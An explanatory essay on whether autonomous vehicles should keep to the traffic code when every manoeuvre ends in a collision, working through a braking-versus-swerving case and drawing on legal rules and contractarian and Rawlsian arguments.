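# Whether autonomous vehicles should keep obeying traffic rules when a collision is unavoidable

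## Traffic rules, road users' claims and unavoidable collisions

An autonomous vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver. Its developers program it to follow traffic rules, which in ordinary traffic serve everyone at once, because a car that keeps its lane, speed and distance rarely has to choose whom to endanger. Occasionally, though, a car may reach a position where every available manoeuvre ends in a collision. One manoeuvre may be lawful and another unlawful, and they may hurt different people. Continued compliance is the rule that the car should still choose only among the lawful manoeuvres.

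This form of the question comes from AVEthics, a French research project. Dogan (2016), in *Ethics policy for automated vehicles*, announced that philosophers, roboticists and psychologists would work for 36 months from September 2016, with about €150,000 of public money, on a publicly acceptable policy for such situations. Gerdes and Thornton had asked something similar in a 2015 chapter of *Autonomes Fahren*, namely whether traffic laws should be a constraint on the car or one factor to weigh against others. The project's main paper, *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020), put avoiding harm to people above the traffic code. Four of its five authors later set out a different ranking in *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023). That paper describes several ways of choosing between collisions, one of which, called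 contractarian, requires the car to keep following the code. The reason, taken from de Moura's doctoral thesis, is that the code settles conflicting claims in normal driving, so a person harmed after the car stopped following it could dispute the fairness of the choice and perhaps sue the party it favoured.

### Two pedestrians and a cyclist

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, within the speed limit, on a two-way street when two pedestrians step into its lane 12 m ahead. The car needs 0.2 s to detect them and apply the brakes, and then slows at 8 m/s², which is about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road. In the other lane, a cyclist is riding lawfully towards the car. Assume the car can only brake in its lane or cross the centre line.

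Suppose it brakes. A speed of 50 km/h is 13.89 m/s, so the car covers 13.89 × 0.2 = 2.78 m before the brakes bite, and 9.22 m remain. Under constant braking at a rate *a* over a distance *d*, the speed falls from *v₀* to *v* according to *v*² = *v₀*² − 2*ad*. Here that gives

*v*² = 13.89² − 2 × 8 × 9.22 ≈ 45.4, so *v* ≈ 6.7 m/s, or about 24 km/h.

The car hits the pedestrians at that speed, roughly 1.1 s after they step out. It would have needed 14.8 m to stop, less than three metres more than it had. At 44 km/h it would have stopped in time.

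If the car brakes in its lane, the cyclist is the favoured party, whom the manoeuvre spares or hurts less, and the pedestrians are the disadvantaged party, whom it hurts or hurts more. If the car crosses the centre line, these roles are reversed. The cyclist is also an uninvolved road user, someone who had no part in the events that made the collision unavoidable. Under continued compliance, the car brakes and hits the pedestrians, because crossing the line into oncoming traffic would break a rule and braking does not.

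The choice between hitting two pedestrians and hitting one cyclist depends on the severity of the injuries as well as the number of people hurt. In their 2020 paper, Evans and colleagues measure harm mainly by how abruptly a collision changes a person's speed, and they set the threshold of severe injury for a pedestrian at 6.94 m/s, or 25 km/h. The pedestrians in this case fall just under it. They could still be severely injured, because the threshold comes from accident statistics and age alone can change the risk considerably. The cyclist is moving towards the car, which makes the impact more severe. Neither outcome is certain, because the car may slide or a pedestrian may jump back. Engineers therefore compare manoeuvres by expected harm, which is the harm a manoeuvre would do to a person in each possible outcome, weighted by the probability of that outcome.

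### What the car decides

Driving software usually works on three levels. In the scheme Dogan, Chatila and colleagues adopt in *Ethics in the design of automated vehicles*, a strategic level handles goals and plans, a tactical level supervises, and an operational level carries out the actions by steering and braking. The tactical level has to take other road users into account, so the choice between the pedestrians and the cyclist happens at that level.

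*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) explains how a vehicle's motion planner makes such choices. The planner takes in the road ahead, the signals, the obstacles and the other road users, predicts what those road users will do, and calculates a path over roughly the next ten seconds. It picks the path that does best on criteria its developers have set. Some criteria are hard limits, such as not colliding, and others are things to minimize, such as jerky braking. The developers of a driverless car therefore set its response in advance, whereas a human driver in the same situation reacts in a fraction of a second and explains the reaction afterwards, if at all.

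A rule about whom to hit is useful only if the car reacts to people in its path. That is not a safe assumption for one newer kind of software, in which a single large model plans a path more or less directly from camera images. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, inserted pedestrians and stationary cars into real driving scenes and compared the path each model planned with and without the obstacle. When a pedestrian was about to cross one second ahead, a little more warning than in the worked case, the rate of safe plans changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point for four of the six models. Even in the study's best result, which came with two seconds' warning, 62% of the plans were unsafe. A short round of extra training on edited scenes made one model brake much better, so the weakness looks fixable. All six models are openly released, and the results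 may not carry over to commercial fleets.

### The traffic code and the law around it

The traffic code is the written rules on lanes, speed, following distance, right of way and other aspects of driving. In the United States, each state writes its own, drawing on a model text called the Uniform Vehicle Code. D'Amato and colleagues identify three basic duties in it, which are staying in the lane, keeping a reasonable distance and driving at a reasonable speed. The wording is less precise than a programmer would want. A driver must keep to a single lane "as nearly as practicable", and both speed and distance must be "reasonable and prudent".

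Traffic law is wider than the traffic code, since it also includes the duty of care, court decisions and defences. The duty of care is the legal duty to take reasonable care not to injure other road users, and it extends beyond the written rules. The Uniform Vehicle Code requires drivers to take due care not to hit pedestrians, regardless of its other provisions. California's jury instructions state that ordinary care can include swerving as well as braking, where swerving would be a reasonable way to avoid the collision. The important defence is necessity, which excuses or justifies breaking a rule to prevent a greater and imminent harm.

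A manoeuvre can therefore breach the traffic code without being unlawful all things considered. Few people would blame a driver who crossed the line to avoid two pedestrians if the other lane were empty. The case is hard because the cyclist is owed the same care as the pedestrians. As the 2023 chapter words it, continued compliance requires the car to follow the *code*. A rule requiring it to follow traffic law as a whole might permit different manoeuvres.

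### What a claim is

A claim is what a road user can fairly demand of the vehicle's behaviour, above all not to be injured by it. Claims are moral and do not depend on anyone going to court. Evans and colleagues hold in the 2020 paper that everyone in or near the car has such a claim simply by being there, and that the claim is stronger the worse the injury they face. Each claim is a reason for the car to act in a certain way, but a stronger claim can outweigh it.

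In normal driving the car can satisfy all the claims. It can slow down and leave the cyclist more room, which delays people by only a few seconds. Claims conflict when the car cannot satisfy one without defeating another. In the worked case, the conflict is between the people outside the car. The passengers are barely involved, because a car is so much heavier than a pedestrian or a cyclist that the impact hardly changes its speed.

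The 2020 paper borrows from contractualism, a family of moral theories that test a principle by whether each person affected could reasonably reject it. Like those theories, it does not add up different people's claims, so two claims do not automatically outweigh one. Each pedestrian's claim is compared separately with the cyclist's, and the strongest single claim wins. The paper is not entirely consistent on this point. When it ranks groups by how acceptable the public would find it to spare them, it gives preference to the group with more high-ranking members, so the number of people can affect the outcome.

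### When a collision counts as unavoidable

In an unavoidable collision, also called a dilemma situation, every manoeuvre still open to the vehicle leads to a collision. Robotics has a related but stricter concept, the inevitable collision state. *Inevitable collision states* defines it as a state from which a robot eventually hits an obstacle no matter what path it follows, given how both the robot and the obstacles move. According to the textbook section *The region of inevitable collision*, the set of positions from which there is no escape grows with the square of the speed.

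The AVEthics work defines a dilemma in two ways. The 2020 paper gives the car three duties: to protect its passengers, to protect other road users and to obey traffic regulations. A dilemma arises whenever every available action breaches at least one of these duties, which would include a case where the car can save a pedestrian only by crossing into an empty lane. In the 2023 chapter, a dilemma arises only when the car predicts that all its actions will end in a collision. The narrower 2023 definition is the relevant one for whether cars should keep obeying traffic rules when a collision is unavoidable, because a car that can cross into an empty lane can still avoid hitting anyone.

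Even the narrow definition needs numerical thresholds before a car can apply it. Theodoridis and colleagues set apart the cases in which braking at 8 m/s² could not prevent the crash. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), a method for generating test crashes in simulation, counts a collision as avoidable if at some moment beforehand the car had 5 m of free space to the side, or more space ahead than *v*²/(2*a*) + 1.5 metres, with *a* at 6.5 m/s². At 50 km/h that formula requires 16.3 m, while the worked case requires 14.8 m. The 12 m available is too short under either figure. Had the pedestrians stepped out 15.5 m ahead, braking could have avoided the collision under the worked case's figure but not under *Teach-to-Crash*'s. Whether a car designed to change its rules in a dilemma did so would then have depended on which figures its developers had chosen.

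*Determining the Nonexistence of Evasive Trajectories for Collision Avoidance Systems* points out that most motion planners cannot determine whether a collision-free path exists. They search for one, and a failed search does not prove that there is none. When a car classifies a collision as unavoidable, it has usually only failed to find a collision-free path among those it tried.

### How rare such cases are, and why they need a rule

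Unavoidable collisions are probably very rare. D'Amato and colleagues say that dilemmas are not common, and Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, complain that rare, high-stakes dilemmas have drawn attention away from routine decisions such as how to overtake a cyclist. Good figures are scarce. In the simulations of *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024), 141 of 3,730 runs (just under 4%) contained an unavoidable collision, but the method is designed to generate dangerous scenes, so this figure does not show how often such collisions happen on real streets.

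Elements of unavoidable-collision dilemmas do occur in real traffic. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) relays Waymo's account of a car in Los Angeles that struck a pedestrian, swerved into the opposite lane and hit one of the company's driverless cars. The car swerved after the first impact, so this was hardly a choice between victims, but the swerve did involve a vehicle that had nothing to do with the original danger.

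Better engineering will make unavoidable collisions rarer but won't eliminate them. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, observes that a passenger car takes about three seconds to stop from 100 km/h, and that nobody can reliably predict what everyone nearby will do for that long. Even flawless automated cars would still share the road with pedestrians, cyclists and deer.

Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that telling a car simply to brake does not avoid the ethical question, because the car distributes risk among road users whatever it does. In the worked case, braking means hitting the pedestrians. That may well be the right answer, but it needs a defence like any other. France's national committee on digital ethics reported that it had discussed the dilemma and had no recommendation to make (CNPEN, 2021).

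Developers must specify in advance what a car does when every available action leads to a collision. According to Evans and colleagues in the 2023 chapter, an earlier planner from de Moura's group eliminated every action that led to a collision, then chose the best of those that remained. When a collision is unavoidable, this method leaves no action to choose.

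## Working out who may claim what under the traffic code

The argument for continued compliance rests on the premise that the traffic code is "the mechanism to treat conflicting claims in normal situations". Evans and colleagues assume this in the 2023 chapter but do not defend it. An earlier passage in the chapter seems to contradict it by holding that in regular driving the car can satisfy every road user's claim to safety at once, which would seem to leave no conflicting claims for the code to treat.

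### What each rule lets people demand

D'Amato and colleagues describe traffic codes as a system of reciprocal responsibilities. Each rule gives one road user a duty that another can count on. Under the lane rule of the Uniform Vehicle Code, a driver must make sure the move is safe before leaving a lane, so a person in the next lane can demand that the car stay out until then. The following-distance rule protects the driver in front, who can brake hard without being hit from behind. The speed rule covers "actual and potential hazards", so on a natural reading a driver must slow down for a child playing beside the road as well as for one already in it. The duties are reciprocal because people change places, and almost every driver who must keep a distance from the car ahead also has a driver behind who must do the same.

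Right-of-way rules determine who goes first at intersections, in turns and at crossings. For example, drivers must yield to pedestrians in a crosswalk. The due-care clause applies in addition to these rules and protects both pedestrians and anyone "propelling a human powered vehicle", including the cyclist in the worked case. A pedestrian who crosses in the wrong place loses priority but is still entitled to have drivers take care not to hit her.

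*Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) calls the driver's duty of care towards pedestrians asymmetrical. The driver has to proceed defensively and anticipate what others might do. Dutch law goes further, according to the case study of the Netherlands in Prakken's *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*. The owner of a motor vehicle must pay for injuries to a pedestrian or cyclist unless the accident was due to *force majeure*, roughly an event that no driver could have been expected to allow for. Courts seldom accept that defence. Someone suddenly crossing the road does not normally count as *force majeure*, because drivers ought to expect it. A Dutch driver who has the right of way and obeys every rule can therefore still owe damages.

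### Two cars at a junction

Suppose two cars approach an unsigned junction at 30 km/h, one from the south and one from the east, and would reach the middle together. Each driver would like to cross without slowing down. The area where their paths cross is 7 m wide and each car is 4.5 m long, so at 8.33 m/s a car needs (7 + 4.5) / 8.33 ≈ 1.4 s to clear it. Ignoring the time lost in braking and speeding up again, the possibilities are these:

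| | Eastern car goes | Eastern car waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Southern car goes** | The cars collide | Eastern car loses about 1.4 s |
| **Southern car waits** | Southern car loses about 1.4 s | Neither car moves |

Two of the four outcomes are good, but the drivers have to pick the same one, and without a rule each must guess what the other will do. Under the Dutch rule, drivers give way to traffic from the right. The eastern car is on the southern driver's right, so the southern driver waits. The eastern driver can now demand a clear junction immediately, and the southern driver can demand one a moment later. Each can meet the other's claim because they no longer need the same piece of road at the same time, so they cross without colliding.

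At a stop sign, Rule 171 of the British Highway Code requires a driver to stop behind the line and wait for a safe gap. Sartor and colleagues translated the Code's junction rules into a logic program and connected it to a traffic simulation. A simulated car stops at the sign, then queries the program to check whether it may enter the junction.

The junction shows how both statements in the 2023 chapter can be true. Road users' demands for *space* conflict all the time in normal traffic, but if everyone takes the space in the order the code sets, their claims to *safety* mostly do not conflict. The car can satisfy all the safety claims together largely because the code has already dealt with the competing demands for space. Evans and colleagues' argument depends on this distinction, though they do not draw it.

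It also needs a modest idea of safety, because a car distributes risk even in ordinary traffic. A car overtaking a cyclist as a van approaches must decide how close to go to each, and moving away from one means moving towards the other. The car can meet everyone's claim not to be injured, but it cannot meet a claim to be free of risk, which nobody could fairly make against a moving car. The cyclist can demand a reasonable margin. In a representative German survey, Krügel and Uhl found that people's preferred manoeuvres differed significantly from mere collision avoidance, and that people would accept some risk themselves to benefit others. So the public seems to care how risk is distributed even in ordinary driving, and words like "reasonable and prudent" only loosely determine that distribution.

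### Why the order may be fair

A rule can prevent collisions without being fair. For example, requiring the cheaper car to give way would prevent collisions at a junction as efficiently as priority from the right. The argument holds that someone injured by a car that stopped obeying the traffic code has a complaint about fairness, so its premise needs more support than the code's convenience.

The need for coordination partly explains why a driver may claim priority. Prakken notes that people need clear and precise rules to coordinate their actions in traffic, where there is no time to reason from first principles. The eastern driver keeps going because she expects the southern driver to wait, and if he doesn't, he endangers her because she trusted the rule. This is a good reason to follow whatever rule is in force, but it would apply to the cheaper-car rule as well. Priority from the right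 has another advantage, which is that most drivers come from the right about as often as from the left. The political philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice*, imagines people who settle in advance "how they are to regulate their claims against one another". Rawls had the basic institutions of a society in mind, but a similar test can be applied to junctions. Drivers who had to choose a rule before knowing which road they would arrive on would have little reason to reject priority from the right, while owners of cheap cars would have an obvious reason to reject the cheaper-car rule.

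A second argument concerns what drivers owe each other for keeping to the rules. *The Principle of Fair Play* (Simmons, 1979) quotes a 1955 essay in which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that people who restrict their own liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. Rawls developed the idea in 1964. In his version, a person who has accepted the benefits of a scheme has a duty to contribute if the scheme is just, benefits everyone, depends on nearly everyone's cooperation, and makes it possible to enjoy the benefits without contributing. Traffic fits this description well, because a driver who runs stop signs gets home faster and is safe only because other people stop at theirs.

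Simmons argues that the duty holds even when breaking the rule does no harm, using the example of a town that bans watering lawns in the evening to preserve water pressure. Half the residents could water without any loss of pressure, but a resident who does so still takes advantage of those who hold back. By the same reasoning, a driver who runs a stop sign at an empty junction treats other drivers unfairly, if only slightly.

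The fair-play argument is weak where people have not accepted the benefits they receive. Simmons imagines a mad doctor who kidnaps a man and injects him with a drug that makes him stronger and cleverer. The man owes nothing for this benefit because he did not accept it. A company that runs driverless taxis clearly accepts the benefits of orderly roads, but a child who lives beside a main road and has to cross it to reach school hardly does. Fair play is therefore a much better argument for holding the company to the code than for holding the child to it. Rawls later gave up on fair play as the basis of a general duty to obey the law, but it is more plausible as a basis for the company's duty, because running a fleet of cars is much more voluntary than living in a country.

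George Fletcher's *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) offers a third argument, based on risk. Fletcher, a law professor, held that people must put up with the risks that everyone in a community imposes on everyone else, but are entitled to compensation for injuries from a *nonreciprocal* risk, one greater in degree and different in order from the risks they impose in return. Two aircraft flying near each other create reciprocal risks of a mid-air collision, while an aircraft flying over a house creates a nonreciprocal risk because the house does not endanger the aircraft. Motorists driving normally endanger one another about equally, but a negligent driver imposes more risk than the others do.

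This rests on a principle of equal security, which Fletcher modelled on Rawls's first principle of justice. Under it, each person has a right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. Evans and colleagues quote the same sentence of Rawls and, apparently independently of Fletcher, derive almost the same principle for cars. If the principle is right, the code's rules on lanes, distance and speed not only keep traffic moving but also define the normal driving whose risks motorists can fairly be asked to bear.

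Fletcher's argument works between motorists, but Fletcher classes motoring as a nonreciprocal risk to pedestrians, who can do little damage to a car, and leaves open whether the risks of driving and cycling offset each other. In a footnote, Fletcher considers a motorist who hits a pedestrian walking to his own parked car. Fletcher says it needs further thought whether their risks are reciprocal because both of them drive, or nonreciprocal because only one was driving at the time. The theory also concerns who should pay, and it allows that society may need some activities that distribute risk unequally. So reciprocity does not show that equal rules are fair to pedestrians. It suggests that motorists owe them extra protection, such as that provided by the due-care clause or the Dutch liability rule.

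Fletcher's comparison requires the risk from the cyclist's perspective as well as the vehicle's, and driving software may not measure both. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent planners that minimize risk consider it only from the automated vehicle's perspective.

### Vague rules and missing ones

If the code is too vague to determine who may go where, it can't settle anyone's claims. Prakken finds Dutch traffic rules fairly concrete compared with law in general, but they still contain many vague terms. Drivers must keep right "as much as possible". They must stop at a yellow light unless they are so close that stopping is not reasonably possible. A general article forbids both endangering and impeding traffic, and these aims can conflict. Police in California once stopped a Google car that was holding up a long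 queue at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone, because Google had capped its speed for safety. Prakken thinks the car would have broken the Dutch article too.

Following distance shows the problem this vagueness creates for a programmer. If two cars travel at 50 km/h and can brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap equal to its speed multiplied by its reaction time. That is 2.8 m for the car in the worked case, which reacts in 0.2 s, and about 21 m for a human who takes 1.5 s. The driver in front might well disagree that 2.8 m is "reasonable and prudent", and the rule contains no number to settle the question. Prakken proposes that government and industry agree on standards that turn such terms into figures. Such a standard would only have to define a safe way of complying with the term, not capture its full legal meaning.

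Rules can also conflict, though most codes provide for this. In the Netherlands, traffic lights override priority signs, temporary signs override permanent ones, and a police officer's instructions override them all. A tram has priority even when it comes from the left. In 2002 the Dutch Supreme Court settled a conflict that the statutes had left open. It decided that drivers who change lanes, turn or reverse must give way to all other traffic, even where the ordinary priority rules would give them priority.

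The traffic code leaves some gaps. If four cars arrive together at a four-way junction with priority from the right, every driver has to give way to another, so the rule doesn't determine who goes first. In practice, one driver waves another through. Tennant, Neels and colleagues (2021), in *Code, Culture, and Concrete*, report an earlier survey in which 88% of 8,971 people across 15 countries agreed that the road has unwritten rules. The written code is therefore only part of the mechanism for handling conflicting claims, and Evans and colleagues overstate its role if they mean that it is the whole. But it may be enough for their argument that the code settles the conflict at hand. It clearly gives a cyclist in her own lane priority over an oncoming car that crosses the centre line.

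### Rules that people break

Human drivers often break the traffic code. Tennant and colleagues describe how British authorities allow a discretionary margin above the speed limit before they enforce it. Prakken's examples are speeding slightly along with a queue of other cars, and changing lanes where it is forbidden to pass a stationary vehicle when nothing is coming. Prakken concludes that rules should guide the behaviour of autonomous vehicles rather than govern it.

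This somewhat weakens the argument from fair play. On Hart's account, the right to other people's restraint belongs to those who have shown restraint themselves, so a habitual speeder is in a poor position to complain when others speed. It weakens the claims of pedestrians and cyclists much less, because they gain nothing from motorists' speeding and have not agreed to it. D'Amato and colleagues find nothing in the traffic code that justifies exceeding an absolute speed limit merely because drivers do it routinely. They add that strict compliance by automated cars would have a practical advantage, because legislators could then change how the cars behave by changing the code.

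Sartor and colleagues want a single code for human and automated drivers as a matter of fairness, so that automated cars do not make driving harder for everyone else. That seems right for the written rules, but a car that keeps exactly to the speed limit may be a nuisance to surrounding drivers who exceed it. The examples of tolerated rule-breaking are minor speeding and manoeuvres into empty road, which are not evidence that people have stopped relying on oncoming cars to stay on their own side.

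### Whose order is it?

A more serious worry is that the order was never fair to pedestrians. Tennant and colleagues argue that current traffic laws result from lobbying that put cars ahead of other road users. Britain's first Highway Code, published in 1931, carried advertisements for the Royal Automobile Club and the Automobile Association. Its architect, Mervyn O'Gorman, was vice-chairman of the Royal Automobile Club and wanted tolerance for speeding drivers and more control over how pedestrians crossed the road. In American cities, pedestrians gave up the roadway mainly because cars were dangerous, and those who kept using it came to be called jaywalkers. The effects persist even where pedestrians have priority. Pedestrians hurry across crossings, and in some places drivers are less likely to yield to people from certain racial groups.

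On Rawls's version of fair play, an unjust scheme creates no duties at all, so this history could defeat the argument. Simmons doubts that the condition should be so strict. If the point is that nobody should carry a full share of the burdens without a fair share of the benefits, then an unfair scheme excuses only the people it treats badly. Simmons suggests that burdens might be proportionate to benefits. On the roads, this would leave motorists and fleet operators fully bound by the code and ask rather less of pedestrians. The history is therefore a much stronger reason to be wary of holding a pedestrian's mistake against her than it is to exempt cars from the rules.

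It is also a reason to improve the rules. *Knowing their place on the roads* assesses conditions for walking and cycling against a standard of political and social equality, to support changes to transport policy, planning and law. Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, argue that regulation of automated driving, including how it handles the risks of everyday driving, must be acceptable in principle to every reasonable citizen, whatever their religion or moral outlook. A traffic code does not pass that test just because it is old, but a manufacturer's private ranking of road users would be less likely to pass, and citizens would have no vote on it.

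### Who had priority over whom

Suppose the two pedestrians in the worked case step out where there is no crosswalk. American traffic codes generally require pedestrians to yield there, so the car has priority in its lane and the pedestrians have broken the rule. The cyclist has priority in the other lane and has broken no rule. If there were a crosswalk, the car would normally have to yield, and its operator would bear much more responsibility.

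Even without one, it isn't certain that the car did everything right. It was within the speed limit, but the Uniform Vehicle Code also requires a speed that is reasonable given potential hazards, and at 44 km/h the car would have stopped in time. If the pedestrians had been standing at the kerb in plain view, looking at their phones, 50 km/h may have been too fast. If they ran out from behind a parked van, the car has a better defence, though some would say that a row of parked vans is itself a hazard. The Dutch code is more exact and requires that a driver always be able to stop within the distance he can see to be clear. The car needed 14.8 m to stop, so it passes if it could see at least that much clear road just before the pedestrians appeared.

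The code treats the pedestrians and the cyclist differently. The cyclist can demand that the car stay out of her lane, but the pedestrians have no matching right that it enter her lane to save them. That counts in favour of braking. But these are claims to road space, and the car owes due care to all three people. The code sets out the car's duties to the pedestrians and to the cyclist, but has no rule that ranks the cyclist's claim not to be injured above the pedestrians'. Continued compliance would in effect add such a rule.

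## Deciding whether the code should still bind when every option collides

It is not obvious why the cyclist's priority in her lane should still matter once the car is bound to injure somebody. Evans and colleagues address this in two sentences of the 2023 chapter, warning that the disadvantaged party could challenge a choice made outside the code as unfair.

As it stands, this is a thin argument. Any choice that puts someone in hospital opens the door to questions about fairness, including the choice to brake. The argument needs a reason to think that the questions would be harder to answer if the car had dropped the code. Here is one way to supply it:

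1. In ordinary driving, the traffic code settles road users' conflicting claims.
2. Road users rely on the code as common terms. They accept its burdens and plan around the protection it gives them.
3. Those terms are still available when a collision becomes unavoidable, because at least one manoeuvre open to the car complies with them.
4. A car that drops the code at that moment decides whom to injure on other terms, which the injured person had no chance to know, accept or plan around.
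5. It is unfair to injure someone on such terms when common ones are available.
6. So in an unavoidable collision, the car should choose only among manoeuvres the code allows.

Only premise 1 and the conclusion appear in the chapter. Premise 3 is sometimes false, since a car can reach a position where every manoeuvre breaks a rule. The argument depends most on premise 5, because someone could accept the other four and still think this kind of unfairness matters less than the number of people hurt.

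### What the cyclist would lose

Suppose the car crosses the centre line and hits the cyclist because its software favours the larger group. She knew the rules of the road and chose her route accordingly, but nothing in them warned her that a car might enter her lane to avoid two people stepping off a kerb. A manufacturer could publish its software's priorities, but few cyclists would read them, and they would have to read a different set for every make of car.

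She would also lose the protection of being treated on the same terms as everyone else. The code mostly assigns priority by where people are and what they are doing, but software can easily use other criteria. Evans and colleagues imagine a coffee machine that hands out coffee unprompted and turns out to serve young men but never old women. The pattern is discriminatory even though the machine has no opinions about age or sex. Their own theory gives each road user a *valence*, a weight that strengthens or weakens that user's claim according to criteria such as age, gender or type of road user. They intend valences to reflect things like vulnerability and fairness rather than popularity. If the car must keep obeying the code, no valence can make an unlawful manoeuvre eligible. But valences can still decide between lawful manoeuvres when the car cannot bring everyone's expected harm below a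 danger threshold.

Predictability also matters, though mainly before the emergency. The emergency lasts about a second, so a person who needs 1.5 s to react could not use her knowledge of the car's rules to get out of its way. But the car's predictability makes it possible for her to ride beside oncoming traffic at all.

Whoever is hit can also ask why the car hit them and not someone else. If the car hits the cyclist, the answer is that there was only one of her. If it brakes and hits the pedestrians, the answer is that they stepped into a lane where the car had priority, and it braked as hard as it could. They may not like this answer, but it refers to a rule they could have known, which would have protected them if they had been in the cyclist's place.

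Finally, the public would lose some control over how cars behave. Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez argue in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?* that how cars should behave in an emergency is a political question rather than a moral one. A driver whose brakes fail asks "what shall I do?", while a legislature regulating thousands of cars asks "what shall we do?" They would rather not let buyers choose between more and less altruistic software, or let each company set its own code of ethics for its fleet.

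The argument from public control supports legislatures more than it supports the existing code. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues think a parliament could legitimately require cars to put pedestrians' safety first in most circumstances, because pedestrians are more vulnerable and everybody walks sometimes. If a parliament passed such a law, public control would be a reason to follow it. Until then, public control is a reason to prefer the existing code to a manufacturer's private ranking.

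### The Rawlsian frame

Evans and colleagues start from two of Rawls's principles. They turn the first, on equal liberty, into an equal right to safety. The second treats inequalities as arbitrary unless they can reasonably be expected to benefit everyone. Ideally, then, a vehicle in an unavoidable collision would spread the expected harm equally, and any inequality would have to benefit the people most at risk.

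They derive three restrictions from this. The car keeps following the traffic code. It does not endanger road users who had no part in creating the dilemma. It chooses the remaining manoeuvre that minimises the largest expected harm to any one person, while keeping everyone else's expected harm below the danger threshold.

Continued compliance does not clearly follow from the two principles. Equal safety might well require breaking the code. Suppose a car could cross a line and leave three people with bruises, or stay in its lane and kill one of them. Crossing the line satisfies both principles better. Continued compliance must rest on the further assumption that the code already embodies fair terms and that people are entitled to have those terms kept.

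*On Rawlsian Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (Feldhaus, 2026) discusses a dispute over whether cars should use Rawls's *maximin* rule in collisions. The philosopher Derek Leben had proposed that they should, choosing the manoeuvre whose worst-off victim has the best chance of survival. Geoff Keeling objected that Rawls intended maximin for choosing basic principles of justice, not for every decision. People choose those principles behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides who they will turn out to be. They settle constitutions, ordinary laws and particular cases later, with more information at each stage.

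Keeling's objection counts against the step that minimizes the largest harm, which is a form of maximin. If anything, it supports continued compliance, because a traffic code is ordinary legislation and a car that follows it in a crash applies an existing law instead of going back to first principles. But the programmer works long before the crash and does not know who will be in it, which looks more like legislating than applying a law. Feldhaus is also not entirely convinced by Keeling, and thinks extending Rawls's devices to new settings has often been fruitful.

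### People who had no part in it

Evans and colleagues give two reasons for protecting uninvolved road users. These people may not know about the danger, and they may not have voluntarily exposed themselves to it. Their example is a strict ban on driving onto the sidewalk, whatever is happening on the road. They connect the idea with guideline 9 of a German government commission's 2017 ethics code for automated driving. Under that guideline, people who generate traffic risks must not sacrifice people who have no part in them.

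German criminal law takes a similar position. *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice* (2023) considers the driver of a full school bus who avoids a crash that would kill everyone on board by steering onto the sidewalk and running over a pedestrian. This is not justified under German law, however many lives it saves, but the driver may be excused. The excuse reflects the pressure on a person who would otherwise have to sacrifice himself. An engineer writing the software for a driverless bus is under no such pressure, so it is hard to see how the same excuse could apply.

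Deciding who is uninvolved is difficult. In one passage, Evans and colleagues count everyone engaged in the driving environment as involved, which would include the cyclist. Under that definition, their restriction would protect hardly anyone on the road, so they must mean something narrower in the restriction. In the narrower sense, the cyclist is uninvolved because she did nothing to bring the collision about.

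A toddler who wanders into the lane is involved, because her presence helped make the collision unavoidable. Yet the two reasons for protecting uninvolved people also apply to her, since she did not know about the danger and did not voluntarily accept it. The restriction works best when the people in the car's path are adults who chose to be there.

### Braking hard and never swerving

Mihály Héder, of the Hungarian research institute MTA SZTAKI, proposes a simpler rule. In an emergency, the car should brake hard and never swerve. Héder is also a contractarian, but a more practical one who sees norms for cars as compromises between self-interested people. On this view, the industry should propose a rule and ask for consent instead of searching for moral truths. Agreement should be easier to reach than on most social issues, because the same person may walk in the morning, cycle during the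 day and take an automated cab in the evening.

The most distinctive argument for the proposal is that people could use a car to kill if they know it will swerve to save the larger number. They could jump in front of it to send it into someone else, or fool its object detection to the same end. An accident could also happen without malice, if a pedestrian leaps aside and the car swerves the same way. Héder says that people who first want the car to sacrifice one to save many often backtrack when they hear about such cases.

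The risk of someone committing murder by jumping in front of a car to make it hit another person is probably not large, since the murderer would be trusting the car's software with their own life. A less dramatic version of the argument seems better. If two people can make the car hit somebody else by stepping out together, then people who create a danger can pass it on to people who did not. People can also abuse a car that always brakes by stepping into the road to stop it, but a stopped car is a much smaller problem than one heading for a cyclist.

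These arguments count against swerving into people, but not against swerving into an empty lane, which Héder's rule also forbids. Héder accepts that the rule would cause some deaths that a human driver might have prevented, but expects people to adapt to predictable cars until such situations stop arising. Héder models the rule on the red light, at which drivers stop even when there is no other traffic for kilometres.

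Requiring the car to keep obeying the traffic code is more permissive in principle than forbidding it to swerve, since the code allows some swerves. But when a collision is unavoidable, the two rules require nearly the same thing. American codes let a driver leave a lane only when the move is safe, and here every swerve ends in a crash. A compliant car can therefore do little except brake and steer within its lane.

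### Testing the argument on the worked case

The argument works fairly well for the case of the two pedestrians and the cyclist, because the code settles who may use each lane, the cyclist relies on it, and braking is lawful. The pedestrians' best complaint is still about the car's speed before they stepped out. If 50 km/h was too fast for a street with people at the kerb, the company had already broken the code, and it could hardly defend the injury by pointing out that the car obeyed the code for the last second.

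Braking is also easier to defend here than it seems from the number of people hit. If the car brakes, it hits the pedestrians at about 24 km/h. If it swerved, its tyres would have less grip left for braking, so it would slow down less over the same distance. With the cyclist riding towards it at 18 km/h, the closing speed would be more than 42 km/h. Braking might therefore cause two people moderate injuries, while swerving might injure one person much more severely. Someone who cares most about the worst-off individual would brake without consulting the code.

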